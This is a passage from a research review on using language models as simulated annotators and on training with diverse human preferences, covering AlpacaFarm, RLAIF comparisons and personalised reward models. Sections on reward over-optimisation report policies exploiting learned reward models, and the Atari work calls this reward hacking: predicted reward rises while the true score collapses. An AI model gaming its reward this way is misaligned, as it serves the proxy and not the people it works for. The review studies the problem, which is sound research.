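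On a toxicity task where traits explain about 3% of the variance, Llama-2-70b's predictions explained 17% without a description of the annotator and 40% with one. That gain is too large to come from the traits. The longer prompt probably helped the model do the task at all, rather than giving it much information about the annotator.

Persona descriptions helped most on texts where people disagreed often but only slightly. They could move a prediction from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but rarely from one end to the other, though some real disagreements are that large.

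Models did much better when people's traits explained more of the variance in their answers. Hu and Collier also used 21 questions from the American election survey, with answers from 600 people. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. On questions where traits explained less than 10% of the variance, its predictions often explained almost none. Most of the labelling tasks fall in that range.

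These models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones also have trouble predicting individuals' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions about social attitudes from a US survey and 16 questions about values from a survey in 63 countries. Each prompt gave a real respondent's demographics, and the model had to predict that person's answer. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other people with similar demographics.

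The lookup table was right 58.9% of the time on the US questions, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. The table had the advantage of using real answers to the same questions, which a researcher who needs a simulation may not have. But a pool of personas that does no better than the table gives no information about individuals beyond their demographics.

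The models' answers also depended more on demographics than people's did. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in people's attitudes to gender roles and 60–69% of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. These are the most striking cases, and the median excess was smaller, at 3 to 10 percentage points on the US questions and 3 to 14 on the international ones, excluding one setting in which most of the output was invalid. That is still substantial when a trait explains only a few per cent of the variance among real people.

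When Chen and colleagues asked models for a single answer, the larger model in each family exaggerated more than the smaller one on both surveys.

Yet the same models reproduced the overall split of opinion well. When they gave a probability for each answer to the US questions, their combined distribution differed from people's by only 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The minority in a pool of personas can therefore be the right size but consist of the wrong people.

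*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that simulated respondents both succeed and fail because their answers match what we would expect from a profile much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. This preserves broad differences between groups but removes the many exceptions within them.

A model could exaggerate group differences even if its estimates for each group were correct. In the age example, it could estimate the 61% correctly but give every persona the most likely answer for its age group, which would raise the variance explained by age from 5% to 100%. This is probably not the whole cause, because Chen and colleagues' models also exaggerated the differences when they gave probabilities instead of single answers.

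### Flattened groups

Researchers who say that models "flatten" groups can mean either that models make different groups sound alike or that they make the members of one group sound alike. Hu and Collier cite 2024 work by Wang and colleagues on the second problem. Chen and colleagues present their results as the opposite of flattening, but they mean only that the models did not blur the differences between groups. The models could still have produced too little variety within each group.

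A trait can explain more of the variance either because the groups move further apart or because their members become more alike. Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups and found that they were two to four times as large in the models as among people. In the age example, doubling the gap would change the shares choosing A from 61% and 39% to 72% and 28%, and age would then explain 20% of the variance. Quadrupling it would give 95% and 5%, and age would explain 80%.

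The models were also often wrong about which groups hold which attitudes. In 50–72% of cases, they identified the wrong group as most inclined towards a given attitude. Weakening every trait would not correct these errors.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compares personas with real annotators on two datasets. In the first, six people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslims or immigrants to the UK, and three were researchers with a Western background. In the second, eight experts in gender studies labelled about 4,000 conversations for abuse, with roughly three labels per conversation. The team wrote personas from the published details about these annotators and had Llama2-13B label the same texts as each persona.

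With no randomness in their output, the personas agreed with each other much more than the people did. Krippendorff's alpha among the personas was 0.81 for the tweets and 0.91 for the conversations, compared with 0.35 and 0.65 among people. At the highest randomness setting, the personas' alpha fell to 0.58 and 0.60. The figure for the conversations was slightly below the human one, so randomness alone can produce a human level of disagreement.

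A more telling test is whether it matters who gave each label. Sarumi and colleagues trained small models to predict individual labels and compared versions that received the annotator's identity with versions that didn't. They scored the predictions with F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100.

| Labels | Without the annotator's identity | With the annotator's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets, people | 67.6 | 77.3 |
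| Brexit tweets, personas | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Conversations, people | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| Conversations, personas | 84.6 | 84.4 |

Knowing who the annotator was helped the small models predict people's labels, especially on the tweets, where people disagreed most. It did not help at all with the personas' labels, even though the personas sometimes disagreed with each other.

Sarumi and colleagues also looked for the persona whose labels most resembled each annotator's. For the conversations, seven of the eight annotators were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and the eighth was closest to the persona of another white woman from the UK. None of the other six personas was the closest match for any annotator. For the tweets, the persona of a male Muslim migrant most resembled two of the researchers with a Western background.

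These matches are weak evidence about any particular group. The similarity measure depends partly on how often each annotator uses the "hate" or "abuse" label, and the researchers could not describe each annotator accurately from the published details. Llama2-13B is also a small model from 2023. The test with annotators' identities is more informative because it doesn't require each persona to correspond to a particular person.

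### Following a profile is different from matching a person

Recent models can follow an assigned persona well. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 model versions on 2,460 everyday tasks. Each model received a synthetic profile with hundreds of details, and the task never mentioned the trait under test. For example, a model with a vegan profile might have to order a meal, and would pass only if every dish was free of animal products. The tasks used questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop applications. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, made about four fifths of the checks.

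Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, fully passing 84.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (82.9%), Gemini 3.7 Flash (82.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (82.1%). The weakest model passed 50.5%. The best models usually found the relevant detail in a long profile and acted on it without a reminder, which answers one doubt about personas.

GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of tasks that tested one trait, but only 45.7% of those that tested several. A task with several traits is harder to pass in full even if the model follows each trait equally well, so this drop does not show that the traits interfere with one another. Success in one format did not guarantee success in another, even with a single trait. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 80% of 140 matched scenarios in each of the four formats, but only 64.3% in all four.

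Personas' everyday tastes were also less stable than their values. The typical model followed a persona's taste in food on 81.2% of the questionnaire tasks, but on only 49.3% of the chat tasks, where a scripted partner kept suggesting other choices. Attitudes to risk were much more stable. This matters for preference data because many disagreements there concern tastes, such as those in length and format.

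The benchmark bases its "correct" answer on the assigned trait, not on a real person's behaviour. The two nearly coincide for a strict vegan, but not for most traits. Suppose 80% of people who call themselves cautious with money would choose the safer of two investments. A pool of cautious personas that matched them exactly would choose the riskier one 20% of the time, and the benchmark would mark each of those choices wrong. A pool with a perfect score would never choose the riskier one, which is the kind of exaggeration that Chen and colleagues found. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can use a profile, but no evidence that it gives each trait a realistic weight.

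### Tests against real groups and individuals

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to restore the variety within groups. Given a survey question and a country, the method divides the population by age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant. A language model then writes several different perspectives for each group and predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective. Averaging these distributions gives an estimate for the group, and averaging the group estimates gives one for the country. The method needs no survey answers for training.

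Wu and colleagues tested it on 2,088 questions from international opinion surveys. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and real distributions are identical. Its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses models trained on texts from different communities and produces one distribution per community.

In a separate test on new questions, Demographic Pluralism also had a lower error than a model fine-tuned on real survey answers in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the fine-tuned model had an error of 0.217, the lowest of all, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism.

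Wu and colleagues also compared their estimates with real answers from group members, which they could do for 78.9% of the groups. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the error for these groups from 0.381 to 0.267. This is good evidence that a single perspective represents a group's members poorly.

This result is weaker evidence that the method captures how groups differ. Averaging several predictions tends to flatten the result, which reduces the error on divided questions whether or not the perspectives are realistic. If real groups differ only a little, a method could also score well by predicting the country's average for every group. However, removing the demographic details while keeping several viewpoints usually made the country-level estimates worse, so the details seem to contribute something. Wu and colleagues say their method estimates opinion in populations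 and does not predict individuals.

In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to predict individuals, and they test their model on real preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to forecast prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. During training, the model had to describe groups of traders, predict how each group would react to the news, and combine the reactions into a price. This is meant to teach the model how different people respond to the same information.

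They then tested it without further training on PRISM and on 2,000 English comparisons from Community Alignment. In PRISM, the model predicted a user's scores for several responses, and the researchers counted how often it ranked two responses correctly when the real scores were more than five points apart. In Community Alignment, it had to pick the annotator's favourite from up to four responses.

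| Method | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-4B without the market training | 62.4% | 38.9% |
| SynthesizeMe!, which writes a persona from the user's history | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with the market training | 63.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with examples from the user's own history | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| General reward model with no personalised training | 64.7% | 41.8% |

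Market training improved the model by 0.9 percentage points on PRISM and 3.3 on Community Alignment. Showing the untrained model the user's past interactions did slightly better than market training on both, although chance could explain the difference on Community Alignment. Reward models that the researchers trained separately on each dataset reached up to 69.5% on PRISM and 44.2% on Community Alignment.

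The gain was larger on a third task, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how well a chatbot's answer to a political question represented their view. Market training raised the correlation between predicted and real ratings from 0.54 to 0.65. The prompt for this task included the person's own written answer to the question and their ratings of other answers, which are far better evidence of their opinion than age or nationality would be. A version trained on the same market data without the steps about groups of traders did about equally well, so those steps probably do not explain the improvement.

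Zhao and colleagues also used their model to generate training data for another simulator, which predicted how real people responded to survey questions and behavioural experiments. Training on this data raised the simulator's accuracy on people it had not seen from 44.5% to 60.0%, while data from the original Qwen3-4B raised it to 46.8%. This is their most promising result for simulating individuals, but the questions had fixed options and did not involve comparing chatbot responses.

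On the two preference datasets, the general reward model did about as well as the methods designed to imitate individuals, although it was twice the size of Qwen3-4B and was trained specifically to rank responses. Much of the accuracy on these tasks may therefore come from tastes that most people share. If the reward model ignored who the annotator was, as such models usually do, it could reach 64.7% accuracy without ever predicting that two people disagree.

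## Do training results obtained with simulated annotators hold with human labels?

Simulated annotators have been a fairly good guide to which training methods work better, but a worse one to how much a method helps, which settings suit it, and whether people will like the trained model. The evidence comes from a few experiments in which researchers trained models in the same way on simulated and on human labels. Most of these experiments report only average results, so they provide little evidence about whether a simulation captured who disagrees with whom.

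### AlpacaFarm's parallel test

AlpacaFarm (2023) was the founding experiment on this question for chatbots. Dubois and colleagues wanted to let researchers develop a training method cheaply in simulation and pay for human labels only at the end. They would count the simulation as a success if it ranked methods in the same order as people did.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers and a pool of 13 prompted language models each labelled the pairs. Five of the 13 used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 annotator was told to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers also replaced half of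 the training labels with coin tosses, which flips 25% of all labels on average. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). With the flips, the pool would agree with that majority about 57.5% of the time.

The match between 65% and 66% partly reflects how Dubois and colleagues chose the crowdworkers. They hired the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed most with the researchers' own labels, and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. A less strictly selected group would probably have agreed less with each other and with the pool.

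The team then compared several ways of using the labels. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model towards responses that a reward model scores highly. Best-of-1024 leaves the model as it is, samples 1,024 responses to each instruction and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration picks responses in a similar way and fine-tunes the model on them. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the model on the preferred response in each pair, without a reward model.

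The table shows how often judges preferred each system's responses to those of Davinci003 on 805 test instructions. In the middle column, the pool provided the training labels and also judged the results, but without the flips when judging. In the last column, people did both. Most standard errors are about 1.7 points.

| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
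| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 10,000 (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings are almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Two pairs of systems swapped places. People preferred the starting model to the version with more example answers, and the pool ranked them the other way round. The pool put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead of the PPO model, while people put PPO 2 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour responses from the model they run on, which may have helped ChatGPT, since it powered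 four of the pool's 13 annotators.

### Four methods in the same order

The correlation of 0.98 depends a lot on four ready-made systems that Dubois and colleagues did not train. Almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above a LLaMA model that has never learned to follow instructions. Without those four systems, the correlation across the remaining six is 0.94. Two of the six learned only from example answers, so the preference labels did not affect them.

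This leaves four methods that learned from simulated labels in one case and human labels in the other. They ranked in the same order in both cases, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That is encouraging but limited evidence. The simulation had also influenced which methods reached the human test, because the team left out two others that had performed badly during development. If either works well only with human labels, this experiment could not have revealed it.

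The size of the improvement transferred less well than the ranking of the methods, and a developer needs both to decide whether a method is worth using. PPO raised the starting model's win rate by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration raised it by 5 points in simulation but only 1 with people, which could easily be chance. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation and lowered the win rate by 6 points with people. Some of these differences between simulated and human results may also be due to chance.

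The best settings also differed. The team settled on a weight of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones for the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores. Random flips shrink that scale. If 90% of labels favour response A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by 2.2. After 25% of labels are flipped at random, only 70% favour A, and its lead falls to 0.85. A penalty weight that suited the larger scores would then keep the model too close to its starting point. Since human labels contain noise too, this probably explains only part of the tenfold difference.

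Checking the reward model's accuracy might not reveal the problem. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping labels left accuracy largely unchanged over a range of noise levels but altered the model's confidence. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. Two reward models can therefore be equally accurate and still need different training settings.

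### Does a realistic simulator train a worse model?

The noisy pool was much less successful at training a model that people liked. Dubois and colleagues had people judge models trained with PPO on three kinds of labels:

| Training labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 43% |

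The pool's own judges had measured a 10-point gain for its model, but people saw no improvement. When asked who made Berlin, this model answered that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also made mistakes, such as calling Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more faithful simulator trains a worse model. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model to release. This is sensible for their two simulators, but the evidence for a general trade-off is weak. The single GPT-4 prompt differs from the pool in two ways, since it uses one annotator instead of 13 and has no label flips, and the team did not include a model trained on the pool without flips. The flips alone could explain the pool's poor result, because they make half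 the labels uninformative.

The results with human labels are also evidence against a general trade-off between realistic disagreement and good training. People disagreed with each other far more than repeated labels from the GPT-4 prompt did, yet the model trained on human labels performed best. However, the crowdworkers who evaluated the models apparently came from the same small group that had labelled the training data, which may explain part of this advantage.

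### Why more optimisation can make responses worse

AlpacaFarm's most influential result concerns reward over-optimisation. A reward model learns from a limited number of pairs, so it misjudges some kinds of response. Heavy optimisation is much more likely than light optimisation to select responses that the model wrongly scores highly. If one response in 500 had a serious fault that the reward model scored very highly, best-of-16 samples would include such a response only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for best-of-1024. With more samples, the reward model's score would keep rising while the responses people see got worse.

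*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test in which human evaluators found a model better after 79 steps of PPO but much worse after 158, even though its reward-model score rose throughout.

In AlpacaFarm, win rates rose and then fell with further optimisation when the labels came from humans or the noisy pool of simulated annotators. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they kept improving for as long as the team optimised. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have concluded that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO, which the human results contradict. With human labels, best-of-16 and best-of-1024 both had win rates of about 51%.

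Dubois and colleagues suspected that variability in the labels was part of the reason. They measured it by how often one label differs from the majority of three others. This rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool without flips, 0.43 for the pool with flips, and 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt.

They then trained reward models on labels from the single prompt and from the pool, each with and without flips. Without flips, win rates kept rising as best-of-n drew more samples, whether the labels came from one annotator or 13. With flips, over-optimisation was strongest with the pool, but it also seemed to appear with the single prompt. The differences among the 13 annotators were not enough to cause over-optimisation by themselves.

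Flips make it harder for a reward model to learn slight preferences. Replacing half the labels with coin tosses halves the average difference they show between two responses but leaves about as much randomness, so a researcher would need about four times as many labels to measure a slight preference equally well. The noisy pool may therefore have produced over-optimisation simply because its reward model had too little useful information.

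Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation with noise-free labels from a gold reward model, so it does not require disagreement. How soon it appears must therefore also depend on other things, such as the reward model's size, the amount of data and how hard the researchers optimise.

More basically, AlpacaFarm's test could not show that the pool captured who disagrees with whom, because the reward model was apparently trained on one label per pair, with no information about who gave it. Annotators from rival camps would therefore produce the same training results on average as identical annotators who make mistakes, as long as both groups split in the same proportions on every pair. A match in over-optimisation can at most support a claim about the pairs, for example that people and the simulation were about equally inconsistent overall.

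### How 25% became a standard

Even that claim is doubtful, because the team chose the flip rate to produce over-optimisation rather than basing it on how often people contradict themselves. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and kept 25%, the lowest rate at which over-optimisation appeared.

A rough calculation suggests that flipping 25% of labels is too much to match the crowdworkers' variability. It starts from the pool's variability of 0.26 before flipping and considers two extremes: the annotators disagree to the same degree on every pair, or they all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Reaching the human level of 0.35 would take flips on about 12% of labels in the first case and 15% in the second. At 25%, the calculation gives 0.42 to 0.43, close to the 0.43 that Dubois and colleagues measured, so the approximation seems reasonable.

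At a flip rate of 17.5%, the estimated variability is 0.37 to 0.39, which is above the human level, yet over-optimisation did not appear. Human labels produced over-optimisation with less variability, which suggests that they differ from the simulated pool's labels in some other way that matters for training. For instance, people may disagree on different pairs, or their preferences may be harder for a small reward model to learn. The comparison is imperfect because simulated judges evaluated the models in the flip-rate tests, while people evaluated the models trained on human labels.

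Later researchers nevertheless adopted the noise as realistic. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses AlpacaFarm's data with 25% noise to "more closely model real-world data distributions". *PORT* (2026) takes labels from a gold reward model and flips 30% of them to simulate noisy annotators. Its training method weights the individual tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. With LLaMA2-7B, it beats the strongest method that works on whole responses by 4.4 points, as judged by a GPT model rather than people. This is evidence that the method works despite random flips, but not that it would work when annotators disagree about how long an answer should be.

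*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in existing datasets, including Anthropic's human preference data. This is closer to real use because people's original disagreements remain in the data. Even the 0% condition therefore contains disagreement, and the added flips test a method only against extra errors unrelated to the content of the responses.

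### When people want something else

Researchers compared synthetic and human labels in games and simulated robot tasks years before AlpacaFarm. A big advantage of these experiments is that the game's score or the robot task's reward provides a true measure of success.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared labels from contractors, who judged pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, with labels from a program that applied the true reward without error. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient. In most Atari games, human labels performed similarly or slightly worse, often matching what the program achieved with 40% fewer labels.

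Human labels sometimes led to better training results than labels from a perfect simulated annotator. On one robot task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, whereas the score offered little guidance until the agent had learned to pass them. Each human result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

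Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, looked more closely at why the two kinds of labels led to different results. They tested nine games and also gave the program demonstrations by an expert player. Play was clearly worse with human labels than with simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better in Beamrider.

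The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the synthetic labels, performance barely changed in most games, though it fell substantially in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors therefore explain only part of the gap. The contractors' idea of good play also differed from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the program learned to play passively. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points.

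A simulation with exactly the right error rate would have wrongly predicted that human labels work almost as well as perfect ones in Pong, because it would have been built on the assumption that people were trying to reward the score. The same mistake is possible with chatbots, where it is harder to notice. In a game, researchers can compare people's choices with the score, but if someone prefers a shorter answer than the simulated annotator does, there is no independent measure to show that the person is wrong.

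The Atari experiments also produced over-optimisation, which Ibarz and colleagues call reward hacking. When they stopped updating reward models from successful runs and trained new players against them, the predicted reward rose in three games while the real score collapsed. The problem did not persist when people or the synthetic labeller kept judging new clips during training, because new labels could correct the reward model once the player started exploiting it. How long a simulated or human annotator keeps labelling can therefore matter as well as how accurate the labels are.

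An early study of text feedback found that whether real or simulated feedback worked better depended on the simulation. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) trained a question-answering program on crowdworkers' responses to its answers and on several kinds of simulated feedback. The real feedback worked better than one simulated kind and worse than two others, which were simpler and cleaner than what people wrote.

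### Human or AI labels with the same method

AlpacaFarm tested whether a simulation ranks methods correctly. Other studies keep the method fixed and test whether AI labels train as good a model as human labels do. Training on AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using three existing preference datasets. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2, once with the original human labels and once with labels from a much larger version. People then ranked the summaries and the replies in the helpfulness task, and marked each reply in the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful.

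| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither type of label had a clear advantage. The model trained on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness, but a model that refused every request would also score well on that measure.

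The results were similar even though the AI and human labels often differed. With the best prompt for each task, the AI labels matched the human ones on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful dialogues and 72% of harmless ones. The figure for summaries may be too high because it covers only pairs on which the human annotators were confident.

A smaller labelling model matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summaries, yet people still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly below 71%. Agreement with individual human labels therefore only loosely predicts how good the trained model will be. This makes sense if many of the mismatches are random, because a reward model trained on thousands of pairs can average them out, though not a bias shared by all the labels, such as a preference for longer summaries. Label quality can still matter.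 In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained two models on AI labels of different accuracy, and the more accurate labels produced a significantly better model.

Mixing human and AI labels has given uneven results. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone. *RLTHF* (2025) tested mixtures with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The win rates below are measured against the starting model, and GPT-4o provided the AI labels.

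| Training labels | Anthropic's human preferences | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% replaced by human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels led AI labels by 6.5 points on Anthropic's data and by 1 point on the summaries. The 1-point gap is consistent with the near-equal results from 2023, but the 6.5-point gap conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels were about as good as human labels or better on Anthropic's data. The two studies used different AI labellers and training methods, which may explain why their results differ.

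*RLTHF*'s method did better than all three. It collects human labels for a targeted 6–7% of pairs, trains a reward model using these labels, and then relabels the whole dataset with it. This raises the average win rate, but relabelling with a single reward model removes the original disagreement between people. Liu and colleagues mention 2026 work with a similar aim. It combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, and proves conditions under which the combination recovers human preferences.

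An average win rate can also hide disagreement about the trained models. The even split between Lee and colleagues' two summarising models could mean that evaluators saw little difference between them, or that half consistently preferred one model and half the other. In the second case, replacing human labels with AI labels would leave the average unchanged but give half the users a model they like less.

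## Do methods for diverse preferences work on real disagreement?

Methods for serving users who disagree have worked less well with real people than with the synthetic preference groups researchers first tested them on. One method beat an ordinary reward model by 29 percentage points with synthetic users, but with real users it lost to an ordinary model, though that model had far more training data. Another method kept just over half of its lead when tested with real users. Training on every annotator's label can help a reward model detect the response pairs people disagree about, but only modestly.

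### How researchers build synthetic groups

When Poddar and colleagues developed variational preference learning (VPL), no realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences existed at scale, so they made their own. VPL summarises a user's tastes in a short list of numbers, z. One network works out z from a few pairs that the user has labelled, and a second network uses z and the text to score each response:

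P(the user prefers A to B) = logistic(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

The two networks learn together from many users' labels. A response can get a high score for one user and a low score for another, which is impossible with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

The simplest test data, called Pets, has two users who each rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. They agree on the best and worst animals but swap the middle two, so they disagree on only one of the six possible comparisons. The other data come from the invented UltraFeedback users, who each care about a single quality, which in the two-group version is either helpfulness or honesty.

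The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted a user's choice.

| Synthetic data | Ordinary reward model | VPL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% | 5 |
| Pets, only pairs on which the users disagree | 63.3% | 100% | 37 |
| UltraFeedback, two groups | 49.8% | 74.8% | 25 |
| UltraFeedback, four groups | 53.5% | 61.5% | 8 |

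The gain depends heavily on which pairs the researchers keep. With the same two pet lovers, it is 5 points on all pairs and 37 on the contested ones. The two-group UltraFeedback data contain only contested pairs, so if the groups are equal in size, a model with one ranking for everyone scores 50% however good it is. With four groups, several may make the same choice, so each label reveals less about the user, and the gain is much smaller.

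*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows for users who fall between groups. It assumes that each user has an ideal point, representing a perfect response, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. PAL learns a few prototype ideal points and treats each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. For example, if one prototype represents short answers and the other detailed ones, a user with weights of 70% and 30% would like fairly short answers. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and estimates only the weights.

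PAL was competitive with strong reward models on human preferences between summaries and between generated images, and on a partly synthetic dataset based on personas from Anthropic. The PAL team also argues that current preference datasets hide much of the variety in people's tastes, because annotators have to follow rigid rubrics. If so, poor results on real data may partly reflect how researchers collected the data.

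### Why opposed groups are easier to recover

If half of all users always choose the longer answer and the other half always choose the shorter one, a model can identify a user's group from a single label and then predict all of that user's choices.

Now suppose the tastes are weak, so that the first group picks the longer answer 60% of the time and the second group 40%. The best a model can do is guess the user's group from the majority of their labels and predict that group's usual choice.

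| Labels from the user | Accuracy with opposed groups | Chance of guessing the right group with weak tastes | Accuracy with weak tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 68% | 54% |
| 25 | 100% | 85% | 57% |
| 101 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

Most real pairs also differ in ways that people agree about. If length matters on only a quarter of pairs and everyone agrees on the rest, an unpersonalised model can reach 87.5% accuracy. Knowing every user's group would raise this to just 90%.

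Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with less reliable users by flipping 25% of the answers from which it infers a user's tastes, and it still beat the earlier methods. This test is easier than it sounds because, with two opposed groups, the majority of eight answers points to the right group about 93% of the time even when a quarter are wrong. The flips also seem to have affected only these answers, not the choices VPL had to predict, so they made users harder to identify without making their choices less predictable.

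### Representing disagreement without identifying users

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

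Borda count ignores how much people care. In one published example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose these are 80% of users, and each loses one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, while each other user gains ten. Mentioning the grants gives an average benefit of 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to score responses that omit them higher because 80% of the labels favour those responses.

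Distributional preference learning (DPL) estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance. A high variance suggests that people disagree about the response, but it doesn't show who likes it. On the two opposed UltraFeedback groups, DPL predicted users' choices correctly 49.6% of the time, no better than an ordinary reward model.

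Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a small artificial problem and on HH-RLHF. Some HH-RLHF annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest response, and others the one that did not comply with a harmful request. DPL detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The annotators were real people, but they were divided mainly by the instructions they received, so this test resembles one with synthetic groups.

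MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose 90% of users would score one answer 9 and the rest would score it 2, while everyone would score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher average, 8.3, but MaxMin-RLHF favours the second. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods whose developers relied on simulated disagreement and chose both what users disagreed about and how often. Mistakes about who belongs to which group could do serious harm with this method, because a small group can determine the outcome.

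### Can reward models detect pairs that divide people?

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on real disagreement. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

The ordinary models scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about the winner as when they agreed on one. For one model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

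A language-model judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner, compared with 42.6% of ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). A simulated annotator of this kind rarely indicates that people would disagree.

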